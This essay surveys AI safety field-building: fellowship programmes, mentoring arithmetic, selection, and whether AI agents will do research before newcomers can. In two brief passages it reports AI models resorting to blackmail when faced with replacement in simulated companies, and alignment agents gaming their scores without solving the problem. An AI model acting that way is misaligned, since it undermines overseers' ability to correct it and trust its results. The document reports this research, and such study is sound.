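Fellowships would have little to offer without research. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The least helpful mentors generally had little time or little mentoring experience. Astra's mentors include Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They also include Owain Evans and Jan Betley, so fellows can study emergent misalignment with people who worked on the paper that first reported it.

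Training programmes also produce research. Anthropic's fellows helped to discover subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences written by another model picks up that model's traits, such as a preference for owls. In another project, they tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers would resort to blackmail when faced with replacement. *AI 2027* began as a scenario that two Astra fellows worked on with Daniel Kokotajlo. Such work can attract readers who have never heard of the programmes behind it.

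Some fellows become mentors quickly. Aryan Bhatt worked with Shlegeris as an Astra fellow, then joined Redwood, where he now runs a team, and is an Astra mentor himself. Adam Kaufman also stayed at Redwood after doing MATS there. Redwood has provided mentoring for MATS and recruited from it, although Shlegeris described the two as representing different philosophies.

He thinks MATS is "at the very least competitive" with Redwood's approach and that it has contributed to a huge amount of research he is glad exists. He also believes the field is somewhat better off each year because of capacity-building done that year or the year before. If he is right, much of the benefit comes soon enough to matter even on short timelines. Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to do some of this work alongside their research, which fits Greenblatt's view that the two complement each other. Bergal would go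 further and have some researchers leave for field-building organisations.

### Do programmes staff the companies building advanced AI?

The skills of a good safety researcher are also useful for making AI more powerful, which people in the field call capabilities work. If programmes send enough people into capabilities work, advanced AI could arrive sooner. MATS responded to this objection in 2023. Most of its fellows were graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and MATS expected most would have worked in AI anyway. It also paid much less than an industry internship, to discourage people who were mainly interested in a career in AI.

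The share of alumni who go into capabilities work is uncertain. In the 2024 survey it was 1.4%, or one of the 72 respondents. Two more alumni in capabilities work replied too late for the main results and would have raised it to about 4%. In the 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS cited career-tracking data with eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, which is 11% of the alumni in either kind of job.

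Even 11% may be acceptable. Another participant imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, with MATS adding 500 to each group. That split is far more pessimistic than any of the figures above, but the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would still fall from 10:1 to 7:1. If AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, the extra 500 capabilities researchers would shorten a five-year timeline to advanced AI by about three months. By then the 1,500 safety researchers would have done about 7,100 years of work, compared with 5,000 years without MATS. The tradeoff would look worse if some safety problems need time more than people, because everyone working on those problems would lose three months.

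A few people can also have far more influence than the average. A critic of Bergal's essay argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was loosely a result of earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI. If so, those efforts may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the efforts for these companies should also credit them with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks, without which the world would be less prepared for the same technology. She also expects any acceleration to be much smaller in future, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere. Her second point is stronger, since a few hundred fellows a year cannot add much to an industry of this size, though one of them could still found the next important company.

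A job title is also not enough to tell whether someone's work serves safety or capabilities. Anthropic's fellowship began with safety research, but USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) also lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, which could serve either purpose. A safety team that makes a model more obedient may also make it easier to sell. Research-led growth has the same problem, because companies can read any published paper and offer its author a job.

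## Does a short deadline favour better researchers over more of them?

MATS offers a place to about one applicant in eighteen. If advanced AI may arrive soon, the field could lower that bar so that more people are working before the deadline. Or it could raise the bar so that the few people able to supervise newcomers spend their time on those who will achieve the most. The choice depends largely on how much researchers differ in what they achieve and how early anyone can tell who will achieve more.

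### How uneven is research output?

In most sciences, a small minority of researchers write a large share of the papers. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) followed 152,043 Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021 and ranked them by output within their disciplines, giving more weight to papers in prestigious journals. The top 1% produced about 10% of the national output, and the top 10% produced almost half. If 10% of scientists produce half the output, they average nine times as much per person as the rest ($\frac{50/10}{50/90} = 9$). These shares hardly changed over the thirty years, although Polish science grew a great deal.

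There seem to be no comparable figures for AI safety. If its researchers are as uneven, one recruit from the top tenth would produce, on average, as many papers as nine from the rest, though paper counts don't measure usefulness.

Top researchers do not always stay on top. Kwiek and Roszka cite a study of French physicists in which 66% of the top group kept their position over twelve years, and one of Italian scientists in which only 35% did so over ten. If rank were pure luck, about 10% of a top tenth would remain, so past output does predict future output. Even so, a funder who backed the top Italian scientists would have seen most of them fall out of the top group within ten years.

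Some of the difference arises because scientists whose early work gets noticed find it easier to win grants and posts, which help them produce more. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, argue that prestigious journals strengthen it. Their earlier article describes a test of how a journal's prestige affects citations. Two researchers found 4,532 pairs of identical papers published in two different journals, and the copy in the higher-impact journal got twice as many citations.

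Reputation may matter in machine learning too. In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 17,942 papers from the three main conferences. Including how central a paper's authors were in the network of collaborators reduced their model's error in predicting citations by only 2.4% to 4.8%. Some of that may be because well-connected authors write better papers in ways the model could not detect.

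Cumulative advantage takes time to build up, so it cannot explain the differences among the youngest scientists, some of whom seem superb from the start.

A fairer comparison would give everyone the same problem and the same resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came close, with 24 experienced AI researchers and eight open-ended machine-learning tasks. Each person had 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip. The same AI agent wrote and ran everyone's code, so the results depended mainly on which experiments people chose and what they concluded from them. Performance still varied a great deal, although the best AI model outperformed even the best experts. The strongest researchers first measured how much a result changed when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. With about three people per task, we can't tell how much of the variation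 came from lasting ability and how much from a lucky first idea. But everyone had relevant research experience, so a group of newcomers would probably vary more.

Companies may pay the most sought-after AI researchers over a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc earns, according to Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers*. Epoch AI calls vastly superior skill the "naive explanation" for this gap. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can gain a lot from someone who makes slightly better decisions about how to use it, so a modest difference in skill could justify a huge difference in pay. AI safety organisations have much smaller computing budgets, so the same person would be worth less to them financially.

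Another study that Kwiek and Roszka cite found that star scientists may also raise the productivity of the organisations they join, mostly through the people hired after them. Recruiting an outstanding researcher early could therefore make a later expansion more productive.

### Too few mentors

The field's shortage of supervisors also affects whom organisations hire. In the late-2025 interviews behind MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, employers said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations with no mentoring to spare hire only people who need very little of it. Because they cannot risk a bad hire, they rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the candidate, more than on publications or interviews.

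As a result, many people apply for safety jobs and few get hired. 80,000 Hours reports that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small fraction have what the employer wants. Those few tend to get several offers each. The best candidate is often significantly better than the second-best, and some organisations struggle to hire anyone, especially for senior posts.

If that is right, one more average applicant makes almost no difference, because the employer would have rejected them anyway, while an excellent one can fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to somebody much weaker. But these are employers' own accounts, and an employer who finds nobody good enough may be asking for too much. Some of the larger organisations in the MATS interviews could have hired more people if not for internal limits on headcount.

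Research managers could relieve part of the shortage by keeping projects on course and helping researchers with problems that do not require a senior scientist. But 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes these jobs as a substantial bottleneck too, because they require management experience, good interpersonal skills and some knowledge of safety research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about their hiring, points out that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. "Better people" therefore does not always mean better scientists, and an experienced manager who frees a few hours of a mentor's week may do more for the field than another promising graduate.

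### When is a newcomer worth a mentor's time?

Suppose a mentor gives a share $c$ of their working time to a trainee for $L$ years. The trainee then produces a fraction $q$ of a full researcher's output until transformative AI arrives, $T$ years from now, after which further research has no value. The mentor gives up $cL$ years of research, so the training pays if

$$q(T - L) > cL$$

Suppose a mentor spends one day a week for six months ($c = 0.2$, $L = 0.5$) training someone who afterwards produces 30% as much as a full researcher ($q = 0.3$). The training takes 0.10 years of the mentor's research time. If the deadline is two years away, the trainee contributes the equivalent of 0.45 years of a full researcher's work. If it is nine months away, the trainee contributes only 0.075 years, and the mentor would have done better to work alone.

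The break-even point is $T = L(1 + c/q)$, which is ten months for this trainee. A higher $q$ makes it earlier. The table shows the net gain in years of a full researcher's work, assuming the same mentor and six months.

| Trainee's output ($q$) | Break-even deadline | Net gain, 1 year left | Net gain, 2 years left | Net gain, 5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 months | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
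| 0.3 | 10 months | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 8 months | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 1.0 | 7 months | 0.40 | 1.40 | 4.40 |

With five years left, a trainee with $q = 0.6$ is worth about seven trainees with $q = 0.1$. With two years left, the stronger trainee is worth sixteen of the weaker ones. With one year left, training the weaker ones takes more work than they contribute, so no number of them would match the stronger one. A short deadline therefore rewards selectivity, because trainees need as much training as before but have less time to contribute, and only the better ones still contribute more than their training takes.

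The deadline has little effect on whom to train until it is close. With five years left, training is worth the mentor's time for anyone who will produce more than about 2% of a researcher's output, which must include nearly everyone who would apply. A five-year timeline is therefore a weak reason to turn people away. The shortage of mentors is a much better reason, because a mentor with room for two trainees should choose the best two whatever the deadline.

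Taking on too many trainees can also lower $q$ for all of them. Suppose a mentor can train two people to $q = 0.3$, but five only to $q = 0.1$ because each gets too little attention. With two years left, training two people yields a net gain of 0.7 years of research, while training five yields 0.25 and leaves the mentor no time for research during the training.

The formula leaves out any useful work trainees do while they are learning, and any training they later give to others. It also assumes that they would have contributed nothing without the mentor. If a strong candidate would have found another mentor a month later, this mentor adds only a month of that person's work, and might achieve more by teaching a slightly weaker candidate who has no other offer.

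A short deadline also favours people who are already good over those who could become very good. Suppose a second trainee needs three years of mentoring at one day a week and then produces as much as a full researcher. This trainee overtakes the one who reaches $q = 0.3$ after six months only if the deadline is more than about 4.8 years away. A programme that selects for long-run promise could therefore choose the wrong people if time is short.

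### Does growth lower standards?

John Wentworth argues for recruiting people at the level of a physics postdoc because he thinks that, as the field grew, most safety researchers ended up working on easier problems rather than the ones that need solving. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth illustrates how this might happen with two invented graduates. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI model to reveal what it really knows. She learns why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a judge find the better answer. He gets some small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks these results do nothing for the problems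 that matter, but that is hard to measure, and people can easily see that Bob is making progress. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easy problems.

Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers notice the hard part of a problem, can't see where to start, and switch within seconds to something easier. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways to approach them. He had in mind the sort of people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He would like such recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field so that they don't pick up its habits. He does not insist on the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself, but he doubts that a doctorate in machine learning gives people comparable technical skill.

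If he is right, more recruits of the usual kind would add very little, since the field would steer them towards work like Bob's. But he says he takes the poor state of the field as given and will not try to convince those who disagree. A reviewer who rated the essay harmful on balance replied that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly choosing problems that people can solve. The reviewer also repeated Leo Gao's comment that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. A more favourable reviewer found the account of newcomers turning back insightful, but thought people with good taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

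Gao's point matters for the choice between quality and numbers. If poor work merely exists alongside good work, a field can admit many people with little loss to its good researchers. Poor work does harm when it uses up mentors' time or grants, or when newcomers mistake it for good work and copy it.

In *Two Buckets* (2026), dhaniya, a field-builder in Cambridge, raises a similar worry. Publishing on AI safety is now easy, dhaniya writes, because there is so little established research that a few months on a simple problem has a decent chance of producing a paper at a leading conference. People therefore continue with work they do not really expect to succeed. A few years ago, when there was less money and attention, the people dhaniya knew were more willing to stop and reconsider. However, dhaniya admits to having only a sense that the bar has dropped. MATS mentors' ratings of their fellows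 stayed steady as the programme grew, which is weak evidence that it has not.

dhaniya does not conclude that the field should stop growing, since the same money and attention attract very able people who would never have considered AI safety before. The essay divides recruits into two kinds. A few understand what could go wrong, can compare different lines of research and can decide what to work on. Finding another Neel Nanda, or another Beth Barnes, who founded METR, might account for most of the good that dhaniya ever does. Many more people are technically excellent but have no particular views about what the field should prioritise, and Cambridge has hundreds of them. They need a concrete project, computing power and somebody to set the direction.

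On this view, a field can take in many people without lowering its standards if people with good judgement choose the problems. Bob would then be useful, because someone else would have told him which problem to work on. The field would also depend heavily on a small group's judgement. In a footnote, dhaniya wonders whether there are already enough people with good judgement, and whether the real shortage is of technical people working on the right things.

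### A strategy for university groups

After many people's AI timelines shortened in early 2025, *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advised groups to look for people who could make a difference within two to three years. It argued that human safety researchers would be largely obsolete once AI could do nearly all remote work, and cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who saw an even chance of AI reaching that point by the end of 2027.

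In practice, this meant selective courses for highly skilled participants and small gatherings of people who already knew the subject, instead of large introductory events. The essay predicted that selectivity would sustain itself, because new members tend to be about as capable as existing ones. It suggested moving technically skilled students into governance if they could not contribute to technical safety within three years, because governance has even less established knowledge to learn.

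It also advised organisers who do valuable research to guard their time and not to give up full-time research to run a group. It claimed that the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organisers' own. It advised other organisers to ask whether they could become good researchers within two to three years and, if so, to run activities that help them do it, such as study groups on subjects they want to learn.

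One commenter who had started an AI safety club at college regretted much of the time they spent on it, because it took time away from gaining skills and experience in direct work. They believed they had since achieved significantly more through direct work than through field-building.

The commenter is well placed to judge what they gave up to run the club, but not what it achieved. A club's members may not trace their careers back to it, and its benefits continue after the founder leaves. University groups were also the most common influence in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey. Even so, if organisers are often the most able people in their groups, the field loses a lot when they spend their time organising. Running a club half time for two years takes a year of work from somebody who might contribute as much as nine others.

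The essay advised groups to find successors and write down how everything worked even when planning for a short horizon, partly because timelines might turn out to be longer. This was sensible, since Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 38% chance that the change would come in 2025 or 2026, and those years have almost passed without it. A first-year student whom a group turned away in early 2025 because training would take too long could have had nearly two years of training by now.

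### The case for numbers

The more people enter a field, the more likely it is that one of them will be exceptional. If one recruit in 200 is exceptional, a field that takes on 100 people has a 39% chance of getting at least one, and a field that takes on 500 has a 92% chance. So large differences in output between researchers can be a reason to admit more people, rather than only a small elite, if selectors can't recognise the exceptional ones in advance.

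Programmes can identify the better researchers in advance only to some extent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and both assessment scores and later performance follow a bell curve. A programme that accepts the top 5% of applicants would then reject nearly two-thirds of those whose performance would have put them in the top 1%. It would still accept them about seven times as often as a lottery for the same number of places would. Selection is therefore worthwhile, but a field that relies on a single, highly selective programme will lose most of its best candidates. Several programmes with different criteria would lose fewer, as long as people rejected by one apply to another.

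Experts also disagree about what good research looks like. Baig, Joren and Benton built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. They estimated that an experienced safety researcher would choose the same proposal as other experienced researchers in 77% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. This measures agreement, not which research would have worked. If experienced researchers differ this often about written plans, they are unlikely to agree much more often about students who have not yet had time to form one.

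Experience may also be an imperfect guide to research ability. The commenter who defended undergraduates against the short-timelines strategy said that beginners often do the best work. Nobody has counted how often they do, and people remember a brilliant beginner more readily than a competent veteran. But Nanda and Wentworth both lack doctorates, so a recruiter who required one would have rejected them.

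In 2023 many able people could not find a place in the field. Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, estimated that there were between two and twenty times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure was for people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the higher figure was for those who could do so within half a year, given decent mentoring. He had no firm method and relied on the applicants to Apollo Research, which he had just founded, and on people he had seen other organisations reject. He acknowledged that, as a founder, he was bound to be biased.

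One reader commented under the essay that he had led a team of machine-learning engineers and spent a year and a half doing alignment research on his own, while safety organisations repeatedly turned him down. Somebody then offered him a good position. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy replied that the funder wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that she was the only person there working mainly on grants for technical research, so money was not always the obstacle.

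Hobbhahn had heard people argue that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, so it does not matter if the rest cannot find jobs. He replied that nobody can predict who those few will be, and that even they achieve more with a team around them. He added that the same argument would justify stopping the field's growth at any size. A field of 10,000 would also have a small group at the top, probably a better one than a field of 500 could produce, so 500 is not necessarily enough just because a few people do most of the valuable work.

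His upper estimate closely matches the break-even example. Someone who becomes useful after six months of mentoring makes up for the mentor's lost research if more than about ten months remain, even at 30% of a full researcher's output. The difficulty is finding mentors. Hobbhahn thought many fairly junior people would already make good ones, and that new organisations would give them the chance to learn. The arithmetic partly supports him, because if the mentor is only half as productive as a senior researcher, the field loses 0.05 years of research over the same six months instead of 0.10. With two years left, a trainee who reached just 20% of a researcher's output would then produce a net gain of 0.25 years. However, junior mentors may pass on worse judgement, which is Wentworth's complaint about the field.

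Three years later there are far more places for beginners, with roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026, and the main difficulty is now finding a job after a programme rather than getting into one. Yet many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and many don't fill all their places. Either their standards are too high or most applicants are unsuitable, and we can't know which without following up the people they reject. The review considers the supply of young researchers already strong, and favours new programmes that recruit more senior people or train for jobs that are hard to fill.

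Some employers in the MATS Research interviews suggested replacing three-month fellowships with four-week work trials, which would let an organisation screen four or five times as many candidates without using up mentors' time. The candidates would produce little research. But at one day a week, supervising a four-week trial takes about 0.015 years of a mentor's time, so six trials take less time than one six-month trainee. Other employers had found even three months too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. A month may be enough to find someone who can help with an existing project, but probably not someone who could lead the next one.

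## Will AI do the research before newcomers can?

Most newcomers start by helping with somebody else's project, and AI agents can now do much of that work. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing the code for an experiment, running it and reporting the results.) Newcomers may therefore have to make their contribution well before transformative AI arrives, because one more person who can do this research adds little once AI systems do it better and more cheaply.

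Suppose a trainee produces 30% of a full researcher's output after six months of training. The trainee contributes the equivalent of 1.35 years of a full researcher's work if AI systems take over such work in five years, but only 0.15 years if they take it over in one. Transformative AI could be five years away in both cases. AI systems also won't take over all research on a single date, because agents may take over running experiments long before deciding which problems matter.

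### Will beginners fall behind for good?

In the 2026 discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter guessed that perhaps half of the coming year's serious newcomers would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, because the systems would improve faster than they did. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners and more into people further along.

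Another participant disagreed for two reasons. First, capable newcomers will use AI models to learn faster, so they will need much less time than newcomers used to. Second, "very little" of what people in the field achieve comes from their research. The participant said the rest comes mainly from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the risk, but also from building AI tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate.

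The first commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, and that nobody needs five years of research before contributing. But the commenter expected a junior researcher's job to become managing a group of AI agents, which another agent could soon do too unless the person had some minimum knowledge of AI safety. According to a further comment, people who cannot help with research will struggle to advance even if they plan to do other work, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them. The person who replied was sceptical and asked whether this meant policymakers would stop inviting such people to talk.

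Nobody in the discussion offered data for or against the 50% guess. Even if it is right, people who are worse at research than the best AI can still be useful as long as the AI needs someone to choose its problems and check its work. How long that lasts depends on what AI systems can already do and how fast they are improving.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January,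 METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 6.4 months across all the models it had tested, so progress has sped up.

A twelve-week fellowship project takes a newcomer about 480 hours. Going from 27 hours to 480 takes a little over four doublings ($27 \times 2^{4.15} \approx 480$), or about fifteen months. If the trend continues, AI systems will complete half of checkable tasks of that length by early 2028.

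The exact horizon is uncertain, but this has a fairly small effect on the date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One plausible error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would move the date by only about four months.

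Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and this matters more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and fail 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's data, this time at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

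A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate the internal figures would catch up in eighteen months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, newcomers have much longer than the METR trend suggests.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests newcomers have less time. METR studied the company's research in October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at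 Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised.

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model in November, could fully automate AI research. OpenAI announced in September that it had built the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

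### Can AI choose the experiments?

Experienced people might keep their advantage in research taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn's test, TasteVal, measures the last two by having a separate AI agent do everyone's programming. The tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts.

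Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much compute a model and the best human expert on each task needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time and the model needs 10, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At least two experts attempted every task and only the best attempt counted, so the model beat a higher standard than the typical expert. Each attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person.

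Support for the guess that many newcomers will never catch up depends on how we measure the best models' progress. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. Another year at that rate would make it sixteen times as high, and no trainee improves that fast. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. That is an improvement of about 77% a year, which a good trainee might match early on.

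The tasks also suit AI because each comes with a quick, reliable way to score an attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. If it is real, it amounts to only about three or four months of progress at the recent rate.

The test gives no reason to think that people would have been more inventive than AI, since none of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature. The best experts did keep one advantage, their habit of checking whether an improvement was luck. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to find out.

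### AI agents working on alignment

In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that tested AI agents on alignment research. The agents worked on how a weak AI model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if the stronger model reaches its full ability.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and scored 0.23. The Decoder reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with its own workspace, a shared forum and a deliberately vague starting direction. They scored 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

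This was a toy version of the problem, with two small open models, and The Decoder reported in its headline that the result "vanished in production". The agents also found unanticipated ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Anthropic concluded in its technical report that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from proposing and trying ideas to designing tests on which agents can make real progress.

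*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extended this approach to ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, measured the result and tried again many times. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years in the field, about as much experience as a successful newcomer might have in 2029.

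The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop one idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The finding is still discouraging for anyone planning to spend those two and a half years learning to fix faults that a benchmark can already measure. The study deliberately avoided problems that have no such benchmark, like finding out what a model really knows.

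AI systems do worse on tasks without a measurable outcome. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced safety researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals in TASTE, while the researchers would agree with each other on an estimated 77%. The model's advantage over guessing was only a little over a third of the researchers'. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If Anthropic is right that alignment research increasingly depends on designing good tests, this is AI's most serious weakness for that research, and people can help most by designing tests.

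Other subjects show a similar pattern. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published research but did much worse on its concrete approaches. The comparison partly tests whether a model can predict fashion, since researchers don't always work on what they should.

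### Fewer juniors or more?

People who accept this evidence can still draw opposite conclusions about recruitment. One is that recruiting juniors will lose most of its value. A supervisor can now give an agent the well-defined tasks that used to go to a junior researcher, at $22 an hour and without six months of training first. Experienced researchers become more valuable, because they can now use their judgement to direct many agents instead of two or three assistants.

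The other conclusion is that the number of researchers matters more. A newcomer who would once have needed a year to learn to program experiments can have agents do the programming, and may contribute within months. If each person can direct a team of agents, each additional person adds more than before.

Both effects can be large. Suppose agents triple the research that the mentor in the earlier example, who gives a trainee one day a week for six months, could otherwise do on those days. The mentor then gives up three times as much research to train someone. But if agents also triple the trainee's later output, the benefit triples too, and training is worthwhile in exactly the same cases as before. So AI tools strengthen the case for recruiting juniors only if they help juniors proportionally more than they help experts, or if they shorten the training.

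TasteVal suggests that AI models may help junior researchers more than senior ones on well-defined problems. Anyone can now pay for a model that designs experiments more efficiently than the best expert on a TasteVal task, so an expert's years of practice at designing such experiments are worth less. This weakens the case for relying on experienced people, which assumes that good judgement will stay scarce. A beginner who follows the model's suggestions may do about as well as an expert who also follows them, and better than an expert who overrules them.

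Experts seem to keep a larger advantage in choosing problems, designing tests and noticing when a result that looks good is false. These are also among the slowest skills to learn, which supports the case for experience. The technically excellent people dhaniya described, who need somebody else to set the direction, are most at risk because AI agents fit that description almost exactly. The few people with good judgement about what to work on become more valuable, whether or not they are senior.

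A beginner might still develop good judgement faster than earlier researchers did, because AI agents can run experiments in a week that used to take months. A student who tries twenty ideas a year will get more feedback than one who tries two. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves judgement faster, and a student who lets the model choose every experiment may learn very little.

Directing agents also costs money. Astra fellows doing experiments get $15,000 a month for computing, and the April experiment cost about five weeks of that budget, so a funded newcomer could run something similar several times a year. But some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, Udinmwen reports. If safety organisations have a fixed computing budget, adding people mainly divides it into smaller shares, and it makes sense to give the largest shares to the people with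 the best judgement. If money is plentiful, more people can each direct their own agents.

The commenters under Bergal's essay expected money to become plentiful. One predicted that Anthropic's employees and investors would soon donate much more to AI safety, leaving the field short of good people and projects to fund. The commenter concluded that capacity-building should start immediately, because new programmes take time to train people. Anthropic has since gone public, so some of those donors can now sell shares.

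Automation would also remove some of the benefits of research that Dafoe considered most important. Students become better researchers by writing papers, and the field loses that training when an agent writes the paper instead. This is a serious loss if people will be doing safety research for another twenty years, but a small one if AI systems will be doing nearly all of it in three years.

For technical recruits, then, the evidence counts most against long training in carrying out other people's ideas, and much less against a few months' preparation for someone who already programs well and can learn to design tests and check what AI agents produce. Even that person may have only a few useful years as a researcher. A doctorate begun today would normally finish after 2030, so it makes sense mainly for a student who expects AI progress to slow down or who can contribute before finishing.

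### Jobs outside research

Work in policy, management and communication may take longer to automate. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics, works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, according to Newsroom America. A manager may wait a year to find out whether a hire was a mistake, and a policy adviser may never learn whether a different memo would have changed a minister's mind.

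Some of this work also depends on who does it. A legislator may want advice from someone they know and can hold responsible, even if an AI model could write the same advice. Companies and governments can reserve certain decisions for people, as OpenAI does when deciding whether to release a system. Some roles may last longer for these reasons, but AI models can already do some of the tasks within them, such as drafting memos, editing articles and summarising meetings. An organisation may therefore need fewer junior staff for those tasks too.

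The field seems to need people outside research in any case. A post from April 2026 is titled *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists.* Generalists are people who can run a project, hire staff, deal with funders and do whatever else is needed. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one participant wrote that much capacity-building effort was moving towards generalists, policy researchers, operations staff, middle managers, recruiters and communicators.

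Bergal's list of vacancies fits this. In 2026 Constellation was looking for a chief executive, and Kairos, which runs a remote research mentoring programme and supports university groups, wanted generalists who could run whole areas of its work. Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told her that the field was full of projects that needed a founder or were "a couple more great hires" from achieving much more. Grantmakers and founders spend their days trying to fill such posts, so they notice these shortages most, and their impressions may exaggerate the gap between generalists and researchers.

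Two of the careers Bergal describes suggest that people can do well in the field without contributing to research. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off university to study AI safety and decided that she did not want to do research. She worked as a web developer, then founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI. Aric Floyd acted in film and television before hosting the video series AI in Context. Both had help from people already in the field, which counts against the worry that nobody will invest in newcomers who cannot do research. However, these are only two cases, and both people entered the field before AI agents could do much.

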